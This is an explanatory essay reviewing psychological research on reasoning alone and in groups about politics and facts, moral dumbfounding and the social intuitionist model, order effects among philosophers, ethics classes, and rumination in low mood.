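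## Reasoning alone and with others about politics and facts

When researchers gave people a false report of their own political views, many readily explained why they held the views in the report. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that producing such reasons is a large part of what reasoning is for. According to their argumentative theory, people evolved to reason to persuade others and check what others told them, rather than to reach better conclusions on their own.

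The theory starts from the problem that people learn much of what they know from others, who can be mistaken or dishonest. A listener who doesn't fully trust a speaker can still examine the speaker's reasons, so arguments let people learn from each other without complete trust. The speaker has to find reasons and the listener has to judge them, and these tasks call for different habits. Someone who wants to persuade has little reason to look for arguments on the other side. The speaker can also be lazy and start with a weak argument, because a listener who isn't convinced will say why, and answering one real objection takes less work than anticipating them all. The listener should be more careful, since accepting a bad argument can be harmful.

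In remarks quoted in the introduction to Mercier's talk *The Argumentative Theory* (2011), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes the puzzle the theory tries to solve, of why people reason so badly in some situations and so well in others. Mercier and Sperber answer that one-sided reasoning works well in conversation, where someone else supplies the other side, and goes wrong when people think alone. Their theory predicts that groups will solve problems that defeat most of their members, and that people will be stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. It also predicts that people thinking alone will mostly find more reasons for the answer they already favour. The theory treats this motivated reasoning, which is steered towards a conclusion the person already holds or wants, as normal.

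### Four cards

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the following rule is true of all four?

*If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.*

Most people choose the E alone, or the E and the 4. The correct answer is the E and the 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K doesn't matter, because the rule applies only to vowels. The 4 doesn't matter either, since a vowel and a consonant would both fit the rule.

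David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to 143 students in an experiment published in 1998. Only 9 percent of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of the 20 groups of five or six.

Groups have some of this advantage simply because they have more chances to include someone who can solve the puzzle. If 9 percent of students can solve it alone, 38 percent of groups of five and 43 percent of groups of six will include at least one solver. Since 75 percent of groups solved it, discussion seems to have produced the solution in some groups where nobody would have found it alone. However, only about 30 students worked alone, so the true share of solvers could be over 20 percent, which would be enough to explain the groups' success rate.

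Even then, most members of a typical group would have started with the wrong answer, so a majority vote would nearly always have been wrong. The few who were right must have persuaded the rest, which supports the theory's claim that people recognize a good argument when someone else makes it. But anyone can check the answer to the card puzzle, and people don't mind changing their minds about it. Neither is usually true of political arguments.

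### Rejecting one's own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to judge their own arguments as if they were someone else's. In their first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems online and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer.

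For one problem, the researchers used a trick like the one with the swapped photographs. They showed each person their own answer and argument as if these came from another participant, and told them that they themselves had given a different answer. This different answer was the right one for people who had been wrong, and the most common wrong one for people who had been right. A second experiment, with 174 people, used the same trick. The table covers only those who said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the trick.

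| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their original answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their original answer was right | 41% | 43% |

The figures in the top row are less impressive than they look, because rejecting the argument meant keeping the answer people believed they had given, and people usually keep their answers anyway. In the second experiment, participants first answered quickly, then had to justify each answer and could revise it. On the problem that later involved the trick, only 23 of 164 revised their answer.

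The gap between the other two rows is better evidence. When participants justified their quick answers, they gave up wrong ones (17 percent) about as often as right ones (13 percent). When they thought the arguments were someone else's, they were far more likely to reject one for a wrong answer than one for a right answer. As a result, the share with the right answer rose from 43 to 64 percent in the second experiment. Part of this rise might have come from seeing the right answer, rather than from judging the arguments well. Participants who had been wrong now saw the right answer labelled as their own, and some may have kept it because it looked right, whatever they thought of the argument against it. Showing people the right answer without any argument would have tested this.

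About half the participants reported noticing the trick, and the researchers excluded them. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that those who noticed tended to be better at the logic problems, so the rest may have paid little attention. But inattentive people should have rejected good and bad arguments about equally often, and the remaining participants did not.

Whether people agree with an argument may matter more than whose argument it is. Trouche and colleagues cite older research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and hardly distinguished valid from invalid ones. They were stricter and more accurate when they disagreed. This suggests that reasoning with others helps only if someone in the group disagrees. Political discussions among like-minded people typically make their views more extreme, according to research by Schkade,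 Sunstein and Hastie that Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) describe in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*.

### Does thinking alone make views more extreme?

In 1978, the psychologist Abraham Tesser reviewed evidence that merely thinking about something can make people's attitudes towards it more extreme, even if they learn nothing new. In one early experiment, people heard a recording of a pleasant or an unpleasant partner. Some then thought about the partner while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner liked the pleasant one more, and the unpleasant one less, than the distracted people did.

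Tesser's explanation was that an attitude influences what comes to mind. Someone who mildly favours a tax cut will tend to think of points in its favour. After thinking of four points for it and none against, they may decide that they should support it more strongly.

In the poster experiment, writing reasons moved women towards posters they would otherwise have liked less, whereas Tesser's participants moved further in the direction they already leaned. Both results are possible if people adopt whatever view their reasons imply, which strengthens a feeling the reasons support and can reverse one they contradict. Thinking can also make judgments more moderate. In an experiment by Patricia Linville that Fernbach and colleagues describe, people who rated six features of a chocolate-chip cookie judged it less extremely than people who rated two.

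The best test with political opinions is *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025), a preregistered experiment with more than 4,000 people in the UK. It compares two accounts of where opinions come from. One is the political scientist John Zaller's model, in which people asked about a policy average the few considerations that come to mind. If J considerations come to mind, the answer varies by chance with variance σ²/J, where σ² is the variance of all the considerations the person might have thought of. People who think of more considerations should therefore give steadier answers.

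Suppose people's long-run average positions have a variance of 1, and each person's considerations vary around that average with a variance of 2. The correlation between their answers in two surveys is then

1 / (1 + 2/J)

which is .33 if one consideration comes to mind each time and .67 if four do. Getting people to think harder should make a large difference.

The rival account is that feelings settle most political opinions and reasons only justify them afterwards, as Haidt argues about moral judgments. If so, asking people for their reasons should either change their views little or make those views more extreme, as Tesser described.

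Blumenau surveyed 3,010 people in January 2022 and 2,545 of them again in May and June, along with 1,438 new people. Each gave a position on four of six issues, such as the minimum wage, the top rate of income tax and transgender rights. Half of them, chosen at random, had to think very carefully and write down as many reasons as possible for their view before stating their positions. People in this half who took part twice gave reasons both times.

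Stability is the correlation between a person's answers in the two surveys. Consistency is the correlation between answers on different issues. It is high if people who take a left-wing position on one issue usually take one on others. Polarization is how far the typical answer lies from the average. The table shows how much higher each was among people who gave reasons, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

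| | First group, January | First group, May–June | New group, May–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | – | 0.007 (−0.039 to 0.049) | – |
| Consistency | 0.086 (0.013 to 0.149) | 0.100 (0.019 to 0.175) | 0.005 (−0.067 to 0.090) |
| Polarization | 0.000 (−0.029 to 0.033) | 0.016 (−0.024 to 0.051) | 0.024 (−0.019 to 0.073) |

The only sign of an effect is the small rise in consistency in the first group, and that rise did not appear in the new group. It also didn't appear between related issues, such as the minimum wage and zero-hours contracts (which don't guarantee employees any work), where Blumenau had expected it most.

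People who gave reasons put in some effort, but hardly thought deeply. They typically spent 69 seconds on an issue before stating their position, compared with six seconds for the others, and wrote a median of 15 to 22 words, depending on the issue.

According to these results, thinking harder does not make voters' opinions better organized, less stable, or more extreme. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis had found that people rated paintings and jellybeans less consistently when they deliberated, but political opinions showed no such change on average. How closely people followed politics also made little difference, although Wilson and his colleagues had found that analyzing reasons mainly changed the political attitudes of people who knew little.

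Blumenau thinks the results fit the account in which reasons come after opinions, but also suggests that people may base their opinions on reasons and think of the same ones every time. Someone who has heard arguments about income tax for thirty years is unlikely to think of a new one in a minute. The survey also didn't measure confidence, so people who gave reasons may have become surer of the same positions, as the argumentative theory would predict.

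An older experiment by Zaller and Feldman (1992) asked Americans to stop and think before answering, and the results were similarly weak. Stopping to think made views more consistent only among the politically sophisticated, and it did not make views more stable. But the experiment had only 450 participants and covered only three issues.

Writing down reasons is evidently not enough by itself, but discussing politics with other people seems to do more. Blumenau cites studies in which people who took part in organized forums ended up with more consistent and less polarized views than people who did not. Participants in these forums also receive information, hear from each other and vote, so it is hard to tell which part matters. In one 2026 experiment, an AI system guided people's private reflection before they met for a group discussion.

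### Explaining how a policy works

Fernbach and colleagues thought people might moderate their views if they considered how a policy works rather than why they favour it. A reason can be a value or a feeling, so people can give one without understanding the policy. But if they have to explain step by step how a cap on carbon emissions would affect the climate, they may find they can't.

In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a higher retirement age. They then explained how two of the policies work and rated their understanding of those two again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Some had also stated their positions beforehand, and their views became slightly more moderate. Their average distance from the middle of the scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28 points, out of a possible 3.

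A second experiment, with 112 people, compared explaining the policy with listing reasons for one's position. Only explaining made views more moderate. In a third, people who had explained a policy gave less money to groups campaigning on it. These results suggested that the kind of thinking mattered more than the amount, and that people could reduce their own overconfidence without arguing with anyone.

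The moderating effect has not replicated. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two papers that tried to repeat the findings and classifies both as failures. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, each with more than 300 people, and found that none of the key effects was statistically significant. The second paper, by Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), is titled *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*.

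Crawford and Ruscio's participants did report understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but they didn't change their positions much. This can be rational, because someone may support public health insurance because they believe everyone deserves care, even if they can't explain how hospitals would bill for it. But someone who supports a policy only because they think it will lower costs should become less sure when they find they can't explain how.

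### A table of numbers about gun control

Factual questions have right answers, so researchers can check whether thinking makes people more accurate. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment and asked what it showed. In one version, the experiment tested a cream for skin rashes.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
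|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants did not see the last column, which comes from a calculation in Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. People who used the cream were less likely to get better than people who did not. The cream can seem to work at a glance because 223 is much larger than both 75 and 107, but far more people used the cream than went without it, so the fair comparison is between the shares of each group that got better.

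Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns counting the cities where crime fell and those where it rose. For both topics, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban helped and sometimes that it did harm.

The problem was hard, and 59 percent of answers were wrong. People with high numeracy, meaning skill and care with numbers, did better on the skin cream version. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75 percent of those who saw the skin cream version got it right, compared with only 57 percent of those who saw the gun version.

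In the gun version, people's politics affected whether they answered correctly. The effect was apparently larger among highly numerate people, who were best equipped to understand the data. Kahan and colleagues estimated that this group was 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. For people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points.

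Kahan and colleagues argue that people reason this way to protect their standing in their group. One voter's opinion has almost no effect on gun laws, but a voter can lose friends over an unpopular opinion. If a supporter of gun control glances at the table and thinks it shows that the ban reduced crime, they are satisfied and stop there. If the glance suggests that the ban increased crime, they look for a mistake and, if they are good with numbers, find it.

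This resembles the selective laziness that Trouche and colleagues found, since people check conclusions they dislike more carefully than ones they like. It is weaker evidence that reasoning itself makes beliefs worse. The numerate participants did better than others when the correct answer suited them and about as well when it did not, so the gap grew because their skill helped only in the first case. Doing the calculation led people to the right answer, and the errors came from people who didn't do it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as a case in which deliberation increases bias.

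### Does the gap grow with skill?

The estimated difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been as small as four points. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the difference exists. Connor and colleagues list four earlier attempts to reproduce the finding, all successful, including one by Kahan himself and one in Australia on climate change. Their own study, on immigration, had 746 participants, most of them British. Political outlook again affected accuracy, but they found no sign that highly numerate people were more polarized.

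In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) give a much less favourable list of independent replications, with one success, six failures and three mixed results. They count Connor and colleagues' study as a failure, although Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the basic effect. The two lists also include different studies.

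Kahan objected to some of these verdicts in emails published on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018). He complained that researchers were announcing failures to replicate based on studies that were far too small or differed from his in design and participants. His objection is reasonable, because detecting a difference between two gaps takes many more people than detecting one gap.

Stagnaro and colleagues used the original numbers with 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They covered gun control and four other divisive topics. People did show a bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy almost equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the bias was 19 points among less numerate people and about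 2 points among the more numerate, the reverse of the original pattern, though this difference could be due to chance.

This is the best single test so far, and it suggests that being good with numbers doesn't make people more partisan. It also counts somewhat against selective laziness, since under that account numerate people would have checked their reasoning less carefully when the wrong answer suited them.

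Some of the remaining bias seems to come from the difficulty of the task. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) used a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People who can't easily interpret the data may rely on their existing beliefs, and many accept an unwelcome answer once they can see it.

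None of these studies assigned people to think more or less. Numerate people differ from others in many ways, including education, so comparing the two groups tests the effect of deliberation only indirectly. Bago, Rand and Pennycook tested that effect directly in *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), an experiment on true and false political headlines with 1,635 participants. A comparison group judged each headline once, without time pressure. The others first judged it under time pressure while remembering a pattern, which made it hard to deliberate, and then judged it again with no time limit.

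Deliberating led people to believe fewer of the false headlines, but they still believed about as many of the true ones. It did not change how much they favoured headlines that suited their politics.

This counts against the view that solitary reasoning only produces excuses. It also contrasts with the logic problems, where justifying a quick answer hardly helped. False headlines often seem implausible to people who stop to compare them with what they already know, but someone who has misunderstood a logic problem may have nothing to compare the answer with. Still, the experiment deliberately put people in bad conditions for their first judgments. It shows that a few moments of thought correct hasty mistakes, but provides little evidence about whether an hour of thought would help further.

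### Objections to the argumentative theory

One objection is that people who evolved to persuade should be better at it. The arguments in the logic experiments were often poor, and in other research many people asked to defend their opinions could offer no real evidence. Trouche and colleagues reply that starting with a weak argument is efficient when a listener will point out what is wrong with it. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then explain weak arguments as well as strong ones. A better test is whether people improve their arguments after meeting objections, as the theory clearly predicts.

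Some critics accept that reasoning may have evolved for argument but think people now also use it to reflect and plan. The headline experiment supports them. Defenders can reply that the theory predicts one-sided thinking mainly when people already hold a view, and few people have a firm opinion about a headline they have just seen. If that is right, the theory is consistent with people reasoning quite well alone about new questions.

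The experiments also can't show why people reason as they do. People might check their own arguments less carefully because checking takes effort and they already believe the conclusion, which could happen even if reasoning had evolved to help individuals think. The theory's evolutionary claim is therefore much less certain than the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Another criticism is that researchers have defined the skills of producing and judging arguments too vaguely. Some studies test whether people can follow an argument's structure, as logic problems do, while others test whether they can judge its content. Someone who spots a faulty deduction about invented categories may still be unable to tell whether a claim about the minimum wage is true, however much they want to check it.

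People also hear political arguments from sources they trust or distrust. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect trust to affect how hard people try to understand an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made the effort. They compare this to a mathematical proof, which convinces competent readers equally whether or not its author is honest. When Mercier and two colleagues gave people equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people judged them. But the participants were presented with the arguments, whereas voters can choose not to listen.

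The theory is less reassuring about personal choices. *Why Do Humans Reason?* concludes that reasoning favours options that are "easy to justify but not necessarily better", as seems to have happened with the cat posters. Friends can tell a buyer that a house costs more than she can afford or that she has misread the survey, but they can't check whether she will enjoy the garden. If they press her to defend liking it, she may give it up for a bigger garage, which is easier to argue for.

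## Whether moral reasoning justifies judgments or revises them

Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that the reasons people give for moral judgments usually come after the judgments. Someone who says that a neighbour behaved badly will probably think her reasons led her to that judgment. Others will expect her to give those reasons. If she couldn't say why she wants a garden, she could call it a matter of taste, but few people accept that answer about right and wrong.

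People debating this claim tend to conflate three questions: whether reasoning caused a person's first judgment, whether it can change that judgment later, and whether the change is an improvement. The answers can differ. For example, someone could condemn an act on instinct, think of a reason only when challenged, and still change her mind when the reason turns out to be false.

### Haidt's model

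Haidt's social intuitionist model connects moral intuition with conscious moral reasoning through six links. Suppose Ana hears that her colleague Tom has read his daughter's diary.

1. Intuitive judgment: Ana feels at once that Tom did wrong.
2. Post hoc reasoning: She looks for arguments to support this, such as the girl's right to privacy.
3. Reasoned persuasion: She puts her arguments to her friend Ben. If they work, it is because they give Ben a new intuition, perhaps by making him imagine the girl's humiliation.
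4. Social persuasion: Ben may disapprove simply because Ana does, before he has heard any argument.
5. Reasoned judgment: Ana may reason her way to a conclusion that goes against her intuition. Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak. Even then, she may say one thing and go on feeling another.
6. Private reflection: Ana may imagine being Tom, afraid that his daughter is in danger, and so have a second intuition that conflicts with the first.

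Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgment. In his account, people reason like a lawyer building a case and change their minds mostly because of other people, much as the argumentative theory holds. He is describing how people judge, not recommending it, and he cites research by Jonathan Baron showing that following moral intuitions often leads to poor or even disastrous results in public policy.

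Earlier researchers had taken the link between people's beliefs and their judgments as evidence that reasoning comes before judgment. For example, people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. Haidt replied that the opposition might have produced the belief. In a 1993 study, he and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants said that nobody was hurt but still called the acts wrong. Participants' expected discomfort at watching an act predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. This evidence has the same weakness, since an act may bother people because they think it is wrong.

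Haidt also used the jam study against his opponents. If looking for reasons can temporarily change what people think of a jam, interviewers who press people to justify their moral views may not be measuring the views those people normally hold.

### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for the model comes from interviews with about 30 University of Virginia students, reported by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) in *Moral dumbfounding*. In one story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, decide not to repeat it and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the other tasks, which included a story about cannibalism and an invitation to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it.

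The interviewer challenged the students' reasons for condemning the siblings. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point out that the siblings had used contraception. Many students ran out of reasons but didn't change their minds, and said things like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. At the start, 20 percent of the students said what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. So even in the study famous for showing that arguments don't change moral judgments, about one in seven of the students who had condemned the siblings seem to have changed their minds.

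Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had never accepted that the act was harmless. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the claim that the siblings kept their secret, but 25 for the claim that their relationship didn't suffer and 20 for the claim that the act had no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

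They then interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. The interviewer told nearly all of these students that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their judgment, but most dropped reasons they had given earlier, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. These responses are usually taken as signs of dumbfounding, but when the researchers asked directly, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Most of those who had dropped their reasons said they had felt pressured to, or thought they had to answer as if there were no harm.

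Some of the reasons the students dropped were good even if no harm followed. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong by taking the risk, and a student could say the same of the siblings. The interviewer's argument didn't address that objection, but many students gave it up anyway.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason for their judgment. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of the 14 had condemned the siblings, and the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to them. One changed her judgment, one changed her principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

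### Having a reason and using it

These results show that most people have reasons to condemn the siblings, but not that those reasons led to the condemnation. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, give the example of Pat, who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat agrees, but the crowd had nothing to do with his decision. Royzman and colleagues themselves accept that people may conclude an act is harmful because they think it is wrong. If so, the students expected the siblings to suffer partly because they already disapproved.

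McHugh and colleagues gave the story and some counterarguments to 502 people online. Of these, 88 (17.5 percent) said the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Excluding everyone who agreed with a possible reason, as Royzman and colleagues had done, left 84 people, nine of whom were dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues thought this excluded too many, so they excluded people who agreed with a reason only if those people had also mentioned it without prompting and, when the reason was harm, applied it consistently by condemning boxing and contact sports too. That left 345 people, 69 of whom were dumbfounded.

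Agreeing with a reason seems to be a poor sign of having used it. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, 66 had agreed with a statement that should have led them to condemn it. But requiring people to apply a reason consistently is probably too strict a test, and would miss some who did use it. In a smaller study with the same questions, only one person in 111 applied the idea of harm consistently. Someone can worry about what incest does to a family and still enjoy rugby, because the kind of harm matters, and so does what people gain by risking it.

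For years, the original interviews were the only direct evidence of dumbfounding, and no peer-reviewed journal had published them. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, found it in 16 percent of people in one computer version of the task and 20 percent in another. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave a range of stories to three samples, one from China, one from India and one mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Between 9 and 38 percent of people said they couldn't think of a reason, depending on the story and the sample.

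One of these stories casts doubt on what that answer means. A character pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In the Indian sample, 26 percent said that this was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, compared with 18 percent who said so about the siblings. The obvious reason is that the person pushed dies. Perhaps these participants meant that they couldn't think of a reason strong enough to outweigh five lives.

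Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than the original interviews suggested. It also can't show what caused the first judgment. A dumbfounded person may have forgotten an argument that once convinced her, and someone who gives excellent reasons may have thought of them just after judging. McHugh and colleagues add that someone who deliberately applies a rule many times may come to apply it automatically. An intuition can then come from earlier reasoning.

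It is also unclear why some people can't find reasons for their moral judgments. If finding reasons takes mental effort, keeping people's minds busy should make it harder. In *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues found this effect in only two of four studies.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Haidt names philosophers as one of the few groups that reason well, so they should be better than most people at using principles to guide their judgments. Many philosophers distinguish pushing a man in front of a trolley from diverting it onto a side track where it will kill one person. The doctrine of double effect supports this distinction because it holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing a death as a side effect.

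The order in which people consider such cases can affect their judgments. Someone who starts with the push may condemn it and then judge the diversion more harshly to be consistent, while someone who starts with the diversion may accept it and still condemn the push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

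If the philosophers had used principles to judge the cases, the order of the cases shouldn't have affected which principles they accepted. Some of them seem to have chosen principles to fit the answers they had just given. Revising a principle in light of cases is a respectable method in philosophy, but it is only as reliable as the judgments about the cases.

Most philosophers' principles may still not depend on the order of a questionnaire. If 60 percent accepted a principle after one order and 45 percent after the other, the order would have changed the answers of at least 15 percent, but as many as 85 percent might have given the same answer either way.

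In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case. This did not reduce how much their judgments depended on the order of the cases or on how the same outcomes were worded. These effects were also no smaller among people who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

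*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann in Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann tested five biases and found that ethicists were prone to some of them but sometimes had a slight advantage over other people.

### How often arguments change minds

In most of the dumbfounding studies, people gave their moral judgment again after the counterarguments, so these studies also provide evidence on whether arguments can change such judgments. The table shows the share of people who condemned Julie and Mark before and after the counterarguments.

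| Study | People | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues, interviews | about 30 | 80% | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | 28 | 75% | 75% |
| McHugh and colleagues, first online study | 110 | 79% | 78% |
| McHugh and colleagues, second online study | 111 | 71% | 60% |
| McHugh and colleagues, third online study | 502 | 75% | 71% |
| McHugh and colleagues, Indian sample | 181 | 64% | 60% |

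In the three online studies, the number of people condemning the siblings fell from 545 to 510, about 6 percent. Some of that drop could be due to asking people twice, since no comparison group judged the story again without reading the arguments.

Arguments had more effect on a less emotional story. Participants, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, read about a man who promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week and then doesn't. Of about 225 participants, 75 condemned him before the counterarguments and 47 did afterward. The number of them who condemned a family for eating their dead dog hardly changed, from 162 to 158. This fits Haidt's view that reasoning can override an intuition mainly when the intuition is weak.

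A stronger argument and time to consider it may change people's moral judgments, even about incest. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave people the story of Julie and Mark with either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it leads to birth defects, so the disgust is no reason to condemn siblings who use contraception. The weak argument was that making love adds to the love in the world. Some people answered at once, while others had to wait two minutes.

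The strong argument led to milder judgments than the weak one among people who waited before answering, but the quality of the argument made no clear difference among those who answered at once. If people only looked for excuses, extra time should have helped them dismiss both arguments. But the experiment used just one story and one pair of arguments, so it shows that private reflection can soften a strong moral judgment but not how often it does.

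The best evidence that moral arguments change behaviour comes from university classes. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,143 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students read a philosophical article, discussed the topic in a group for 50 minutes, and could also watch a related video. Afterwards, 43 percent of the students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the charity group.

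The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 percent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 percent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent among the rest. Students are less likely to change what they buy for lunch to please a teacher than to change their answers on a questionnaire.

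In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers report a similar fall, from 51 to 42 percent, in a new group of students. They compared these students with others who hadn't taken the class, but didn't assign students to the two groups at random.

The article's argument may have changed the students' minds, but they also heard classmates discuss it, and some may have come to disapprove of eating meat because people they liked did. Haidt's model allows for both influences, so the students' change of mind is evidence against the idea that moral judgments are fixed, but not against the model.

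### When a change is an improvement

The two sides of a moral dispute rarely accept the same standard for judging who is right. A vegetarian will think that the class improved the students' judgment, while a cattle farmer may think the class worsened it. Experiments can still show whether people's judgments depend on things that nearly everyone considers irrelevant, such as the order of the cases, or respond to things that should matter, such as the quality of an argument. By that test, the people who waited two minutes reasoned well, because they responded to the quality of the argument, and the philosophers reasoned badly, because the order of the cases affected their judgments.

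The standard doesn't help much when reflection changes which considerations people emphasize. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which thinking about reasons made people's judgments more sensitive to moral norms, though the difference wasn't significant in one experiment. The time people spent deliberating didn't explain the effect. Whether greater sensitivity to norms is an improvement depends on when the benefits of breaking a rule against harming someone justify breaking it, which is the question these dilemmas raise.

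Even reasons that people invent after the fact may improve their later judgments. Cushman, who ran the studies of philosophers with Schwitzgebel, argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that the instincts, habits and customs people often act on can contain useful information they have never put into words. When people work out what beliefs and desires would have made their action sensible, they may turn some of that information into a form they can reason with.

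Suppose a woman refuses rice that has stood in a warm kitchen all day, because her family never ate it. When her host asks why, she says that it might make her ill. She was actually following a habit, but she is right that the rice could make her ill. She can now apply the idea to other foods and explain it to her children. On this view, a reason can be useful later even if it misstates the person's original motive.

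The argument depends on the action having a sensible basis. A family's food habits may reflect generations of experience with what made people ill, but the order of cases in a questionnaire contains no moral information, and neither does a researcher's secret reversal of someone's answers to a moral survey. People who explain judgments produced in these ways may adopt a principle with an arbitrary basis and then apply it elsewhere. Customs can also preserve prejudices, and someone who finds a respectable reason for a prejudice may hold it more firmly.

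A person who has just thought of a principle to explain a moral judgment could test it before relying on it. She could consider the cases in a different order, or ask someone who disagrees for a case where the principle gives the wrong answer.

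## Thinking about one's own low mood and problems

People who feel low tend to examine themselves. In one survey, a third of people aged nine to 68 said, without prompting, that people should respond to depression by reflecting on the reasons for it. Lyubomirsky and Tkach (2003) describe this survey in *The Consequences of Dysphoric Rumination* and argue that such reflection usually prolongs the low mood.

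The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema's response styles theory holds that how long a low mood lasts depends partly on what people do about it. Some people do something absorbing, such as going for a run. Others ruminate, which means thinking repetitively and passively about their distress and its causes and consequences. A low mood makes unhappy memories easier to recall, so someone who keeps asking "Why am I depressed?" keeps finding gloomy answers, which lower the mood further. Unlike problem solving, rumination doesn't end in a decision or a plan, so the problem remains and gives the person more to ruminate about.

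### Eight minutes of rumination

In the standard experiment, researchers recruit students with many symptoms of depression, whom they call dysphoric, and students with few. They randomly assign half of each group to ruminate and half to distract themselves, typically for eight minutes. *Toward a Better Understanding of Who Is Likely to Be Susceptible* describes a common version of the rumination task, in which people follow 28 prompts, such as to think about "how passive or active you feel". The prompts are neutral and don't tell people to think of anything sad. In the distraction task, people picture things like the shape of Africa or the layout of a classroom.

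When dysphoric students are prompted to ruminate, their mood stays the same or gets worse, while those prompted to distract themselves feel better. The rumination prompts don't make other students sad.

Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema (1995) showed that rumination affects problem solving as well as mood. Students either ruminated or distracted themselves, then imagined problems, such as a friend who seems to be avoiding them, and wrote down the steps they would take. Dysphoric students who had ruminated came up with less effective solutions than both dysphoric students who had distracted themselves and non-dysphoric students who had done either task. Low mood alone therefore can't explain the poor solutions. Lyubomirsky and three colleagues found the same in 1999.

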